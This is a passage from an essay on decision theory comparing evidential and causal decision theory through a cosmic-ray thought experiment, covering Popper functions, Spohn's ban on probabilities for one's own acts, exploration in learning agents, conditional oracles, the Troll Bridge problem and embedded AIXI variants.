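It isn't obvious how the program could become certain in the first place. A fully Bayesian version of EDT would have to construct every possible world and then condition on an act, but each world contains a running copy of the program that has to do the same, so the computation never ends. Taylor considers breaking the loop with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle can end the loop by settling on a fixed point, but if it may answer arbitrarily when a condition has probability zero, it can settle on either of the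 two fixed points. This complicates Soares and Fallenstein's picture of a program with an accurate description of itself. An onlooker could run the program and see what it does, but the program needs something outside its own reasoning to determine which of two descriptions it adopts, since either would be accurate once adopted.

CDT always gives the program a defined value for each bill, so the program takes the $10. Taylor thinks CDT has a difficulty too. If the laws of physics guarantee that the program takes the $10, then supposing that it takes the $5 means supposing that a law has failed, and that failure might have important consequences besides the choice of bill. EDT avoids this difficulty in the cosmic-ray problem because a ray could cause the untaken act without breaking any law, but when Eve supposes that act, she has to suppose the ray as well.

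Taylor first made the argument in a comment on a post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano had published a case for EDT, and *EDT vs CDT 2* (Christiano 2018) acknowledges that he had left out an important argument for CDT, which concerns conditioning on the impossible.

### Giving the impossible act a value

One remedy for the undefined values is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. A Popper function, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, assigns a number to A given B even when B has probability zero. For each B that isn't contradictory, these numbers obey the usual rules of probability, and a product rule connects them:

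P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C)

When P(B) is positive, dividing both sides of the rule by P(B) gives the ordinary ratio for P(A | B). When P(B) is zero, the rule becomes 0 = P(A | B) × 0, which is true for any value of P(A | B).

Suppose Eve faces the choice between $1 and $100, with no rays, and is certain that she will take the $1. With one Popper function, she expects to be $100 richer if she takes the $100. Under EDT she then takes it, and her certainty turns out to be mistaken. With another, she expects that taking the $100 would ruin her, so she takes the $1 and never finds out whether that was true. Both functions are coherent and both define the missing value, but the rules of probability don't determine what it should be.

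In the cosmic-ray problem, Eve doesn't have that freedom if her options are bodily acts. A ray may make her take the $100, so the act has a positive probability even at q = 0. The ordinary ratio therefore applies and fixes the act's value at −$900.

A Popper function can help if her options are decisions and the ray affects only her hand. At q = 0, her deciding on the $100 has probability zero, so without such a function its value was undefined. She can now give a ray probability ε on the supposition that she decides on the $100. That decision is then worth 100 − 1,099ε, and she makes it. But she could also coherently regard a ray as certain on that supposition. The decision would then be worth −$999, since she would end up with the $1 and a hospital bill. To recommend the first function over the second, a defender of EDT needs a reason to think that a ray is no more likely if she decides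 on the $100, and the obvious reason is that her decision has no effect on whether a ray strikes.

### Spohn's ban

Spohn objected to more than extreme probabilities. In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, a comparison of formal models of choice, Spohn (1977) required an adequate model to contain no subjective probabilities for the agent's own acts, apart from trivial ones such as the probability of an act given itself. He rejected Jeffrey's model, in which EDT was first formulated, because it contains such probabilities.

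His main argument is that such probabilities serve no purpose. An agent chooses according to how much she likes each act, which depends on what she expects it to lead to and how much she likes those results. How likely she was to choose the act isn't a factor. An observer couldn't work out that probability from her choices or preferences either.

People do seem to talk about the probability of their own acts. Spohn's example is "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter." He takes the speaker to mean that shorts are unlikely to be the best choice, because the weather will probably be cold and nobody will offer 1,000 marks for wearing them. Once the speaker has to decide whether to put the shorts on, the remark is out of place.

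Spohn preferred a model by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in which each act has its own set of probabilities for the consequences, and these aren't derived from other probabilities. In effect, acts may appear to the right of the bar in P(A | B) but never to the left. The agent still uses EDT's formula, picking the act with the highest expected utility given that act, but she no longer has a q from which to calculate the probability of a ray.

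The ban has a further consequence that bears directly on Eve. Suppose an agent has a probability for some event A, and A is more likely given the act H than without it. We can then work out her probability for the act:

P(H) = [P(A) − P(A | not H)] / [P(A | H) − P(A | not H)]

For example, suppose a ray has a probability of one in a million overall, one half given that Eve takes the $100, and almost zero given that she takes the $1. The formula then gives a probability of two in a million that she takes the $100. Spohn concludes that by assigning an event an unconditional probability, a model treats the event as independent of the agent's acts. The cosmic-ray problem assigns rays an unconditional probability. If Eve obeys the ban and keeps that probability, a ray must be equally likely whichever option she considers, and she should take the $100.

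The options in this model have to be decisions, because Spohn requires acts to be under the agent's complete control, at least within the model. Walking somewhere can count as an act if the model ignores obstacles, but not if it includes them. A ray that diverts Eve's hand is such an obstacle, so in a model that includes rays, her act is deciding to take the $100, not taking it. That decision is worth 100 − 1,099ε whether she has always made it or never has. The calculation no longer includes q, so the threshold of about nine in a million disappears.

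In the case that Soares and Fallenstein described in 2014, a cosmic ray damages the agent's decision-making itself. This agent doesn't completely control its decisions either, so Spohn's model doesn't apply to it. A defender of evidential decision theory who adopts the ban on probabilities for one's own choices therefore has no advice for this agent, good or bad.

Eve can also take the $1 without violating Spohn's ban. In Fishburn's model, the consequences of an act can have any probabilities. Suppose Eve has no overall probability for rays, but starts out certain that a ray will strike if she decides on the $100 and that none will if she decides on the $1. She has assigned no probability to her own choice, and under EDT's formula she still takes the $1. Spohn's ban rules out the reasoning that originally led her to fear rays, but something else is needed to show that the fear is unfounded.

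### Betting on one's own choice

Isaac Levi defends a similar ban under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two claims that the slogan might express. According to the weak thesis, a deliberating agent doesn't give any of her options a probability of zero or one. According to the strong thesis, she doesn't give them probabilities at all.

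The weak thesis solves the five-and-ten problem, which requires complete certainty. But Eve can satisfy it with a q of one in a million and still choose the worse bill when ε is also one in a million. If the thesis applies to bodily acts, even q = 0 satisfies it, because the ray gives taking the $100 a positive probability. So a defender who wants to dismiss her belief needs the strong thesis, and the arguments for that thesis rely mostly on betting.

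Someone who thinks an event has a 45% chance should be equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a ticket that pays $200 if it happens. Spohn argues that this link between probability and betting fails for an agent's own acts, because her willingness to bet depends on how much she would gain, not on the odds. Rabinowicz illustrates the argument with an agent who will do A instead of B if she gets more than 4 extra for it. She accepts a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, since she gains 5 by taking it and doing A. She declines one that costs 4 and pays 6, although the odds are the same, because she would gain only 2. No fixed odds separate the bets she accepts from those she declines, so on this view she has no probability for A.

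Rabinowicz objects that the argument assumes the agent is certain to do A once she has bet on it. This requires her to be certain of her own rationality, which contradicts the weak thesis if she can work out what is rational. He then improves the argument by pointing out that offering a bet can make the act more likely. For example, at q = 0 Eve values taking the $100 at −$900, but if someone offered her an extra $1,000 for taking it, she would gain $100 overall, so she would take it. Her response to the offer is therefore no evidence of how likely she was to take the bill before she heard it.

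Rabinowicz accepts this version, but concludes only that bets are sometimes a bad way to measure belief, not that the belief doesn't exist. An offer made today can also change what an agent does next week, so the same reasoning would deny her probabilities for her future acts, which Levi thinks she can have. Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not change her motives. She agrees on a price for a ticket without any idea whether she will have to buy it or sell it. If she cautiously judges each price by its worst expected result, she will agree only to the price that matches her probability.

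Levi's own argument treats the act and the bet as a single choice. Suppose there are no cosmic rays, and someone offers the agent a ticket that pays $10 if she takes the $100 bill. If she buys it for $10 and takes the $100, she ends up with $100, and no other combination leaves her with more. Levi infers that she should be willing to pay the full $10, which only someone certain of taking the $100 would do. Her probability of taking the $1 must then be zero, and he holds that an act she is certain not to perform isn't one of her options. Irrational acts would then never be options, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to forbid. Levi avoids this conclusion by denying that she has probabilities for her options.

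Rabinowicz replies that the agent is willing to buy the ticket and take the bill together, but may not be willing to buy the ticket on its own. If she has any doubt that she will take the $100, paying $10 for a chance to get $10 back is a bad deal. He compares her to a driver behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to swerve. The reply seems right. Without Levi's inference, the strong thesis has to rest on Spohn's claim that probabilities for acts are useless.

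### Whether the probability does any harm

Eve may have excellent evidence about what she will do before she starts to deliberate. Rabinowicz asks why she should give up an estimate based on that evidence when starting to deliberate gives her no evidence against it. Even if the estimate is useless to her, he says, those who think she should give it up would have to show that it does harm.

In the cosmic-ray problem, an agent's probability q for her own choice can leave her worse off. If two agents follow EDT and differ only in q, the one with q at one in a million ends up $99 poorer than the one with q at one half. But Carl, who follows CDT, can have the same low q and still take the $100, provided that any ray leads to a check-up. The harm comes from combining a low q with EDT, so the case supports rejecting EDT as much as it supports Spohn's view that an agent should not have probabilities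 for her own choice.

Rabinowicz also thinks that these probabilities can be useful, because an agent can save time by not thinking hard about an option that looks unattractive and that she probably won't choose. This is sensible for most people, but not for Eve. When q is one in a million, taking the $100 looks like losing $400 and she is almost sure not to do it, so she would dismiss the option at once and miss her chance to notice the mistake.

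Other philosophers, including James Joyce and Alan Hájek, have also argued that an agent can legitimately predict her own choice, and Joyce's account of deliberation depends on her doing so. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, an agent who follows CDT keeps revising her probabilities for her acts until all those she might still perform look equally good. In Death in Damascus, she stops when she gives staying a probability of 50.05%, because the slightly higher chance that Death is in Damascus then exactly offsets the cost of the journey. The same procedure wouldn't settle Eve's choice under EDT, because her point of indifference is unstable.

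As a compromise, Eve might keep her prediction but not use it when she chooses. Rabinowicz describes a view on which one part of the mind predicts and another part chooses, with some predictions hidden from the part that chooses. Eve could then expect to take the $1 and still choose as if she had no expectation. But she would need a probability of a ray given each option, and she could no longer get those probabilities from her record of choices.

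Rabinowicz argues that EDT can work with such gaps. An agent may have probabilities for consequences given her acts and none for the acts themselves, as long as the gaps could be filled in consistently. For Eve this requirement is very weak. If her options are bodily acts, different values of q between 0 and 1 give every probability from 1 down to 0 for a ray given that she takes the $100. She can therefore meet the requirement whether she ignores rays or is terrified of them.

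### Acts that are not evidence of their causes

Some philosophers propose restricting what an act can be evidence for, which would supply the missing probabilities. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz discusses the suggestion that deliberating agents should regard their acts as evidentially independent of the past. If the suggestion is right, an agent in Newcomb's problem can't treat taking one box as a sign that box B is full, and EDT itself tells her to take both.

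Huw Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, brings the two theories together in a different way, starting from David Lewis's view of chance. Lewis thought nothing deserves to be called chance unless knowing about it would constrain what a rational person believes. For example, someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should normally be 50% confident that it will. Similarly, Price treats it as part of the definition of causation that an agent's causal beliefs constrain the conditional probabilities EDT uses.

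Suppose Eve believes, as most people do, that picking up a bill has no effect on cosmic rays. On Price's view, she should then give rays the same probability whichever bill she imagines taking. She no longer treats her act as evidence of what usually causes it, so under EDT the $100 comes out $99 ahead for any q. Price's view also covers the 2014 agent, whose decision doesn't cause the damage either, while Spohn's view has to leave that agent out.

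Vassend complained that if followers of EDT may adjust their probabilities to fit their causal beliefs, they can copy any verdict of CDT. Price would hardly mind, since he wants EDT and CDT to be the subjective and objective faces of "the same practical coin". He expects critics to call this a verbal trick and say that renaming things can't make an irrational act rational. He answers that his proposal changes some recommendations. He recommends taking one box in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, which he describes as cases where causation is strange. He agrees with CDT in more realistic cases.

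Price therefore needs a way to tell which kind of case an agent is in, and Eve's is not entirely clear. Cosmic rays are ordinary physics, so her case presumably belongs with the realistic ones. But if she never decides to take the $100, then she has only ever taken it when there was a ray, which is a stronger correlation than with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. If a strong enough correlation can persuade someone that her choice influences a predictor, Eve might ask why hers shouldn't persuade her that taking the $100 causes a ray.

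She could answer that only one of the two correlations would persist if she changed her behaviour. If she began deciding on the $100, she would soon have many $100 bills and no more hospital visits than before, whereas if she began taking one box, the predictor would still be right. This is a good reason to treat the cases differently, but it depends on what would happen if she chose otherwise, which her record at q = 0 can't show.

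### Blaming the world model

A simpler reply is that the agent's world model is at fault. A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* objected that Appel's example of the two paths gives a follower of EDT "epistemically unsound credences", which EDT then merely uses. The commenter conceded that the world model is circular under EDT, because it has to include the choice that the agent will base on it.

The objection is fair when the agent's prediction fails, but Eve can also predict correctly and choose badly. The more accurate belief can even lead to the worse choice. We can score Eve's prediction by the squared difference between q and what happens, counting a decision on the $100 as 1 and a decision on the $1 as 0. With q at one in 1,000, she decides on the $100, and her error is 0.998 out of a possible 1. With q at one in a million, she decides on the $1, and her error is one in a trillion. Someone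 who judged only by accuracy would prefer q at one in a million, which costs her $99. Her error is zero at both q = 0 and q = 1, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer q = 1, which would make her richer.

Carl can predict his own choice more easily than Eve can predict hers. In Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe, anyone clever enough to follow Carl's reasoning, including Carl himself, can see that he will take both boxes. He gets the same answer whatever he expected of himself at the start, so he can work out what he will do and then believe it. To work out what Eve will do, we need to know q, which is what her world model is supposed to provide.

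A defender of EDT could require Eve's beliefs about her own choice to be supported by evidence as well as accurate. Eve would need a long run of $1 choices to justify her near-certainty, and she may know that other people nearly always take the larger bill. If she assumes that she is like them, she begins with a high q and takes the $100, which confirms her expectation. This is probably the best defence of EDT for human agents, since it explains why nobody has ever met someone like Eve.

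The problem remains for an agent with good evidence about her own choice. Suppose a program that follows EDT must choose between $1 and $100, and its designer gives it a complete description of the world, including the statement that it will choose the $1. The program reads the description and chooses the $1, so the statement is true. If the designer had written "$100" instead, that would also have been true. The first description isn't false, and the program isn't wrong to believe it. Its only fault is that it costs the program $99, and a designer who takes that into account when writing the description has already made the choice for the program.

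Appel's own agent has good reason to expect that she will go left, so a bad belief can't explain why EDT undervalues the right path by 1,000. The value EDT gives that path is wrong only if it is taken to measure what she would lose by going right.

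## Random trials and small mistakes as a repair

When Eve's self-credence is low, a ray is the most likely explanation for her taking the $100. She could weaken that explanation by supplying another one. Suppose she rolls a many-sided die before each choice. One number makes her take the $100, another makes her take the $1, and on every other number she decides for herself. Computer scientists call this exploration. It gives every act a positive probability, so EDT can always assign each one a value. Eve also sometimes takes the $100 because of the die and not because of a ray.

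### How often the die has to pick the $100

Let η be the probability that the die picks the $100. Suppose that it picks the $1 equally often, that rays strike independently of the die, and that Eve otherwise always decides on the $1. She ends up with the $100 if the die picks it and no ray strikes, or if the die doesn't pick it and a ray does strike:

P(ray | takes $100) = (1 − η)ε / [η(1 − ε) + (1 − η)ε], or about ε/(ε + η)

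This is the earlier formula with η in place of q, so EDT again recommends the $100 once η exceeds about 9.1ε. If ε is one in a million and the die picks the $100 once in 10,000 choices, rays account for 1% of the times she takes it, so she values it at about $90 and decides to take it.

Knowing how the die works changes her conditional probabilities before the first roll, so she doesn't have to wait for the number to come up. But once she prefers the $100, the die costs her money by occasionally making her take the $1. A more expensive check-up requires more exploration, as the table shows for a one-in-a-million chance of a ray.

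| Cost of the check-up | Exploration needed for each bill | Average loss per choice once she prefers the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 110,000 | A tenth of a cent |
| $1 million | 1% | $1 |
| $100 million | 38% | $38 |

In the last row, Eve decides for herself less than a quarter of the time, and the die determines her choice otherwise. Once she had switched, though, she could stop using the die, because she would then expect to choose the $100, and that belief is also self-confirming.

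Exploration can fail if it is too rare. In Demski's figures for Appel's two paths, the chance of a ray is one in a million and the chance of exploration is one in a billion. Eve then values the $100 at −$899, only $1 better than with no exploration. She would have to explore about 9,100 times as often for EDT to give the right answer.

The die must also be independent of the rays. If Eve drew her random numbers from a radiation detector, she might explore mostly when a ray was about to hit her.

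### Beliefs about acts that nobody tries

Researchers who work on learning agents proposed exploration for a different reason. An agent that never takes an act never discovers its mistakes about that act. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how such a mistake can last forever in a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm works like a market in which simple programs trade bets on the statements, and the prices serve as probabilities.

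Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem uses this market to estimate the value of taking each bill. One trader owns most of the money and bets that taking the $10 will turn out badly. The bet is void unless the agent takes the $10. The agent sees the low price and takes the $5, so the trader gets its money back, and the same thing happens in the next round.

One participant in the discussion of the post suggests adding traders who keep the market's probability for every act above some minimum. Another replies that this wouldn't make the rich trader lose any money. That trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10 sometimes. Exploration ensures that this happens, and the agent then learns to take the $10 in all but a small fraction of rounds.

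In the cosmic-ray problem, a rich trader could make money by betting that Eve will need a check-up whenever she takes the $100. At q = 0, the trader wins every time a ray makes her take the bill, so the market's prediction is already correct. Exploration helps Eve by adding occasions when she takes the $100 without being hit by a ray, and these have to make up most of the occasions when she takes it.

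An agent's estimates for rarely taken acts can be badly wrong even when nobody manipulates the market. The agent estimates a conditional expectation by dividing by the probability of the condition, and *Musings on Exploration* points out that dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in the number being divided. If Eve's estimate of that number is off by a hundredth of a cent and she takes the $100 once in a million choices, her estimate of the bill's value is off by $100.

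*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* describes a way to give such estimates less influence. Its agent chooses among models of what its actions lead to, each with a predicted utility. The agent subtracts the utility it expects given that it uses the model from the predicted utility, and multiplies the difference by the probability that it uses the model. It accepts the model's prediction if the product is close to zero. If the agent almost never uses a model, it therefore accepts the prediction even when the difference is large.

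Eve could apply the same weighting to her acts. Under a simple model, she expects $100 from taking the $100 bill, while her conditional expectation at q = 0 is −$900. The difference is $1,000, but she takes the bill only once in a million choices, so the weighted difference is a tenth of a cent. If she tolerates a difference that small, she can trust the model and take the $100. Once she does, her conditional expectation rises to about $100, matching the model. This repair doesn't require a die, but it works by letting her ignore the conditional expectation of a rare act, which is the quantity she is supposed to use under EDT. She also has to get the model from somewhere else.

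### When a random act differs from a deliberate one

In a comment on Demski's *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (2017), Daniel Kokotajlo objects that the results of an act often depend on why the agent did it. If you betray a partner because of a die roll, your partner may forgive you and keep cooperating. Your conditional probability of being forgiven is then well defined but misleading, because your partner would not forgive a deliberate betrayal. Demski agrees, and thinks that treating conditional probabilities as basic would help somewhat, but that you would already need to know a good deal about the situation to get good answers.

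Eve seems to escape this objection, because $100 is worth the same whether she takes it at random or on purpose. But suppose the hospital charges her whenever her act differs from her decision. If she decides on the $1 and the die makes her hand take the $100, she has to pay for a check-up even though no ray has struck. Taking the $100 therefore still nets her −$900, however often she explores. For exploration to help on this reading, the die has to determine her decision before her hand moves.

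When she looks at the die also matters. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* proposes a test for agents that explore. The agent receives an accurate description of its own behaviour and an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore. It has to predict the result of each act. The environment usually carries out the act with the best predicted result, but occasionally it picks one at random. A good agent earns a lot and accurately predicts the result of the act that the environment carries out.

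An agent that ignores the observation does fairly well, because exploration gives every act a positive probability. If it takes the observation into account, it may learn that it won't explore this time, in which case some acts have probability zero and their values are undefined again. Eve would face the same difficulty. Once she sees from the die that the choice is hers, only a ray could explain her taking the $100, so she values doing so at −$900. To avoid this, she has to work out the values before she looks at the die and keep using them afterward, ignoring what she saw.

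According to the post, exploration also fails when a predictor can't tell that the agent is exploring. *Two Major Obstacles* gives an example in which an agent earns a small reward for taking $10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take $5. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent does, so it can't foresee when the agent will explore, and its prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes. The agent learns that taking the $10 always pays a little more, takes it nearly every time, and misses the large reward. For the same reason, a logical inductor that follows EDT learns to betray an opponent who is trying to imitate it.

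A random trial therefore removes correlations whether or not they are spurious. Eve benefits because her correlation with the ray is spurious. But someone who adopted EDT because it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem may find that it recommends taking both once exploration is added.

Exploration doesn't help if the predictor also foresees the random acts, as Demski points out for XOR blackmail. An agent who gets the letter and randomly pays has no termites, while one who gets it and randomly refuses has them. Every random trial therefore confirms the correlation between paying and having no termites, so under EDT Eve should still pay, however often she explores.

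Exploration can also be dangerous. *Musings on Exploration* notes that an agent should not try launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward near the ground to see what happens, and argues that an agent should explore only when it expects what it learns to be worth more than the loss. This would be sensible advice for most agents, but it wouldn't help Eve at q = 0. She expects a ray if she takes the $100, and her record fits this, so she doesn't expect to learn anything useful by taking it.

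One commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* calls exploration a hack and says that an agent's natural uncertainty about what it will do should be enough. Another asks why, in that case, nearly every algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts relies on exploration. The reply is that a gambler who will play many rounds can use what she learns early on. In a single choice, exploration only makes the values defined. Eve's case lies between the two. Her values are already defined, and she gains from the die even in a single choice, but only if she uses it often enough.

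### Mistakes that shrink to nothing

Taylor's proposal in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* keeps the benefit of small mistakes without the agent making any. A conditional oracle is an idealised device that answers questions such as "Is this program more than 60% likely to win, given that it takes the $10?" The agent asks the oracle which bill gives the better chance of winning, then takes that bill. Since the agent's choice depends on the oracle's answers, uncertainty about the answers makes the choice uncertain too.

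An oracle may answer arbitrarily when a condition has probability zero, so Taylor starts from fully mixed beliefs, which give some probability to every possible set of answers. Under such beliefs the agent might take either bill, so questions about both have definite answers. She then considers a sequence of fully mixed beliefs in which the agent's mistakes become increasingly rare. An oracle may answer questions about acts with probability zero only in ways that such a sequence supports. She proves that there are always beliefs that meet this requirement and are accurate about themselves.

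In the five-and-ten problem, this excludes the bad answer. Under any fully mixed belief, even one on which the agent takes the $10 only once in a trillion times, the agent's payoff is $10 conditional on taking the $10 and $5 conditional on taking the $5. An oracle that answers correctly about that belief therefore tells the agent to take the $10. This holds for every belief in the sequence, so it also holds in the limit, and the agent therefore can't settle on the belief that it always takes the $5.

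Taylor compares this to game theorist Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose Left or Right, and both win a prize only if both choose Left. If each expects the other to choose Right, neither can gain by switching, so (Right, Right) is an ordinary equilibrium. But if one player might choose Left by mistake (a "tremble"), the other does better by choosing Left. An equilibrium passes Selten's test only if each player's choice remains best against some pattern of trembles, however small the trembles become. (Right, Right) fails it, much as the belief in always taking the $5 fails Taylor's test.

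Eve's bad belief, her certainty that she will take the $1, passes the test, and so does the opposite certainty. Suppose her options are bodily acts and ε stays at one in a million. As q shrinks towards zero along a sequence of beliefs, rays come to account for nearly all the times she takes the $100, and the value of taking it falls towards −$900. Taking the $1 has the higher value under every belief with q below about 9.1 in a million, and also in the limit. In Selten's game a tremble does no harm by itself, whereas the ray that makes Eve's hand tremble also sends her to hospital.

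We could also treat the ray as a vanishing mistake and let ε shrink along with q. The result then depends on their ratio. If q is always 100 times ε, the $100 is worth about $90 in the limit, and if ε is always 100 times q, it is worth about −$890. A defender of EDT would have to say which kind of mistake is rarer, which the limit alone doesn't determine.

The proposal does better if Eve's options are decisions and the ray affects only her hand. That reply left the value of deciding on the $100 undefined at q = 0. For any q above zero, a ray has probability ε given either decision, so deciding on the $100 is worth 100 − 1,099ε. Taking the limit as q goes to zero gives the same value, so Eve decides on the $100. A Popper function could also have given this answer, but it could have given others. Here the answer follows from the assumption that rays strike independently of what she decides.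 In the 2014 version, where the ray corrupts the decision, the limit again gives the $100 a low value.

With more than two acts, Taylor splits the agent into a chain of smaller ones. The first can take an act or pass control to the second, which chooses between the remaining acts. If the first agent expects the second to choose badly, it never passes control, so the second never has a reason to choose well. Taylor originally thought that fully mixed beliefs prevented this, but later added that they sometimes don't. The limit guarantees that every act has a conditional value, but not that agents behave sanely in the rare situations that determine that value, since their behaviour there barely affects how well they do overall.

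### The troll bridge

The cosmic ray is a physical fault, but an agent can also fear a fault in its own logic. In *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −10.

The agent follows EDT, except that it crosses if it ever assigns crossing a probability of zero. Researchers call this exception the chicken rule. It is meant to keep the agent from being certain that it won't cross, so that the value of crossing is always defined. The agent assigns a probability of zero only to things its logic refutes, so the rule should never make it cross unless that logic is inconsistent. The troll counts crossing because of the chicken rule as crossing for the dumb reason. The agent can then reason as follows.

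1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10. Then I value crossing at −10 and staying at 0.
2. Suppose I cross anyway. I can't have done it for the expected utility, so the chicken rule must have made me cross.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10.

According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. The agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to a payoff of −10, so it stays where it is. It would stay even if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit, because it treats the explosion as certain rather than as a small risk.

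Like Eve, the agent rejects a good act because the act would be a sign that something had gone wrong inside it. But Eve reasons this way only if she starts with a low q, while an agent that accepts the proof does so from any starting point. Exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. A logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls the problem "real and concerning" for EDT but says there may be solutions.

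*Musings on Exploration* argues that the problem is unfair, because we learn what causes what through random trials and the troll punishes exactly those trials. One could design a similar troll for almost any method of exploration, and a troll that blew up the bridge whenever a human felt like trying something new might defeat humans too. This is a reasonable defence of exploration, but it is less convincing as a defence of the agent's reasoning, because the agent concludes that the bridge will certainly explode even though its own logic is probably sound.

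In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, one participant finds the reasoning sane because an agent that could cross only by being inconsistent should not cross. The reply compares the choice to a chess move, which you can't call insane until you have worked out what it leads to. Otherwise you might avoid a move only because it looks insane, when your avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way. Eve's reasoning is circular in the same way. If she first worked out what each bill would bring her, she would find the $100 better and have no reason to think that only a damaged agent would take it.

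The post also considers an ordinary learning program that explores but doesn't reason about proofs. If its initial estimate of the value of crossing the bridge is high enough, it crosses from the start and does well. If the estimate is low, it crosses only at random, the troll punishes it every time, and it may never learn to cross. This program resembles Eve more than the logical agent does, because its starting belief determines which habit it forms.

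### Learning agents that predict their own acts

Most theories of learning agents avoid these questions by treating the agent's acts as inputs from outside the world it is learning about. In a theory that places the agent inside the world, the agent has to predict its own acts too. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) distinguishes a model of the environment, which predicts observations for any acts given as input, from a joint model, which predicts the acts and observations that actually occur together. Eve's record at q = 0 supports a joint model in which the $100 always comes with a ray. Carl needs a model of the environment to predict what happens if he takes the bill on an ordinary day.

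The best-known theory with acts as inputs is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and favours the simple ones. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant called joint AIXI that predicts its acts and observations together. Each time the agent considers an act, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the act, which Wyeth and Hutter identify as a form of EDT. Eve likewise gives more weight to the ray when she considers the $100.

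They prove that this way of learning can fail even in a trivial world, where the agent's reward always equals the 0 or 1 it has just chosen. They prove this by letting an adversary choose the acts, and don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. With a technical correction that makes its probabilities add up to one, the agent learns any deterministic world in which it keeps receiving observations, whatever acts are chosen. They doubt that this extends to worlds with chance events, such as Eve's.

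*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar theory for agents that interact with one another. These agents follow EDT, so two identical ones can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because each treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the true one, but this doesn't help Eve, whose predictions are already true. They also prove that the agents approach an equilibrium in which each one's behaviour is the best response to its own beliefs. Eve's habit of taking the $1 is already the best response to hers.

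*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) requires the agent's model to give every act a positive probability in every hidden state of the world. Eve violates this positivity condition at q = 0. But any positive probability satisfies it, including one in a billion, and Eve still takes the wrong bill at that value.

They also distinguish two ways to apply EDT to a series of choices, conditioning on the agent's next act alone or on her whole plan. The difference could matter a great deal to Eve. Suppose she faces her choice on two days, with independent rays. She thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that she is someone who decides on the $100 both times, and that otherwise she decides on the $1 both times.

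If she conditions only on taking the $100 on the first day, a ray is 1,000 times as likely to be the explanation as her being someone who decides on the $100, and the bill is worth −$899. But if she conditions on taking it on both days, the ray explanation requires two rays, which have a probability of one in a trillion. Her being someone who decides on the $100 is 1,000 times as likely as that. Taking the $100 on both days is therefore worth about $198, against $2 for taking the $1 twice, so she adopts that plan.

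Repetition can therefore replace random exploration, but only if Eve thinks of her decisions as expressions of a stable character. If she instead thought she had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deciding on the $100 each day, two rays would again be the best explanation. For a single choice, the two ways of applying EDT are the same.

Wyeth (2025), *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where some rooms contain enough radiation to flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, planning to behave properly this time, because it plans its acts and never predicts them. An agent that predicts its own acts could learn to stay out, which is a point in its favour because entering the room causes the damage. Eve's mistake comes from the same kind of prediction, applied to an act that accompanies the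 damage but doesn't cause it.

Wyeth shows that such an agent can learn the right value of every act if the corruption always has some fixed chance of producing any of them, and he admits that this in effect assumes exploration. The assumption is enough when a corrupted act has the same results as an intended one. But Eve's rays also bring a $1,000 bill, so she would need harmless corruption about nine times as often as rays. Wyeth's agent never gives an act a probability of exactly zero, but he leaves open what happens when learning drives that probability very close to zero.

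## Bets against agents who separate counterfactuals from conditionals

Soares and Fallenstein used the cosmic ray to argue that an agent's causal expectation for an act, E(U | do(a)), can differ from her conditional expectation, E(U | a). Abram Demski argued in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that the two should be equal, because an agent for whom they differ can be led to accept, one at a time, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss (a Dutch book).

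### Betting on an escape from Death

Demski's example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory. Death foresees whether the agent will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits for her in the city she chooses.

In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) retells a version in which fleeing carries no penalty, so an agent who follows CDT stops wavering only when she gives each city a probability of 50%. Her causal expectation is then an even chance of survival in either city, while her conditional expectation is certain death in both.

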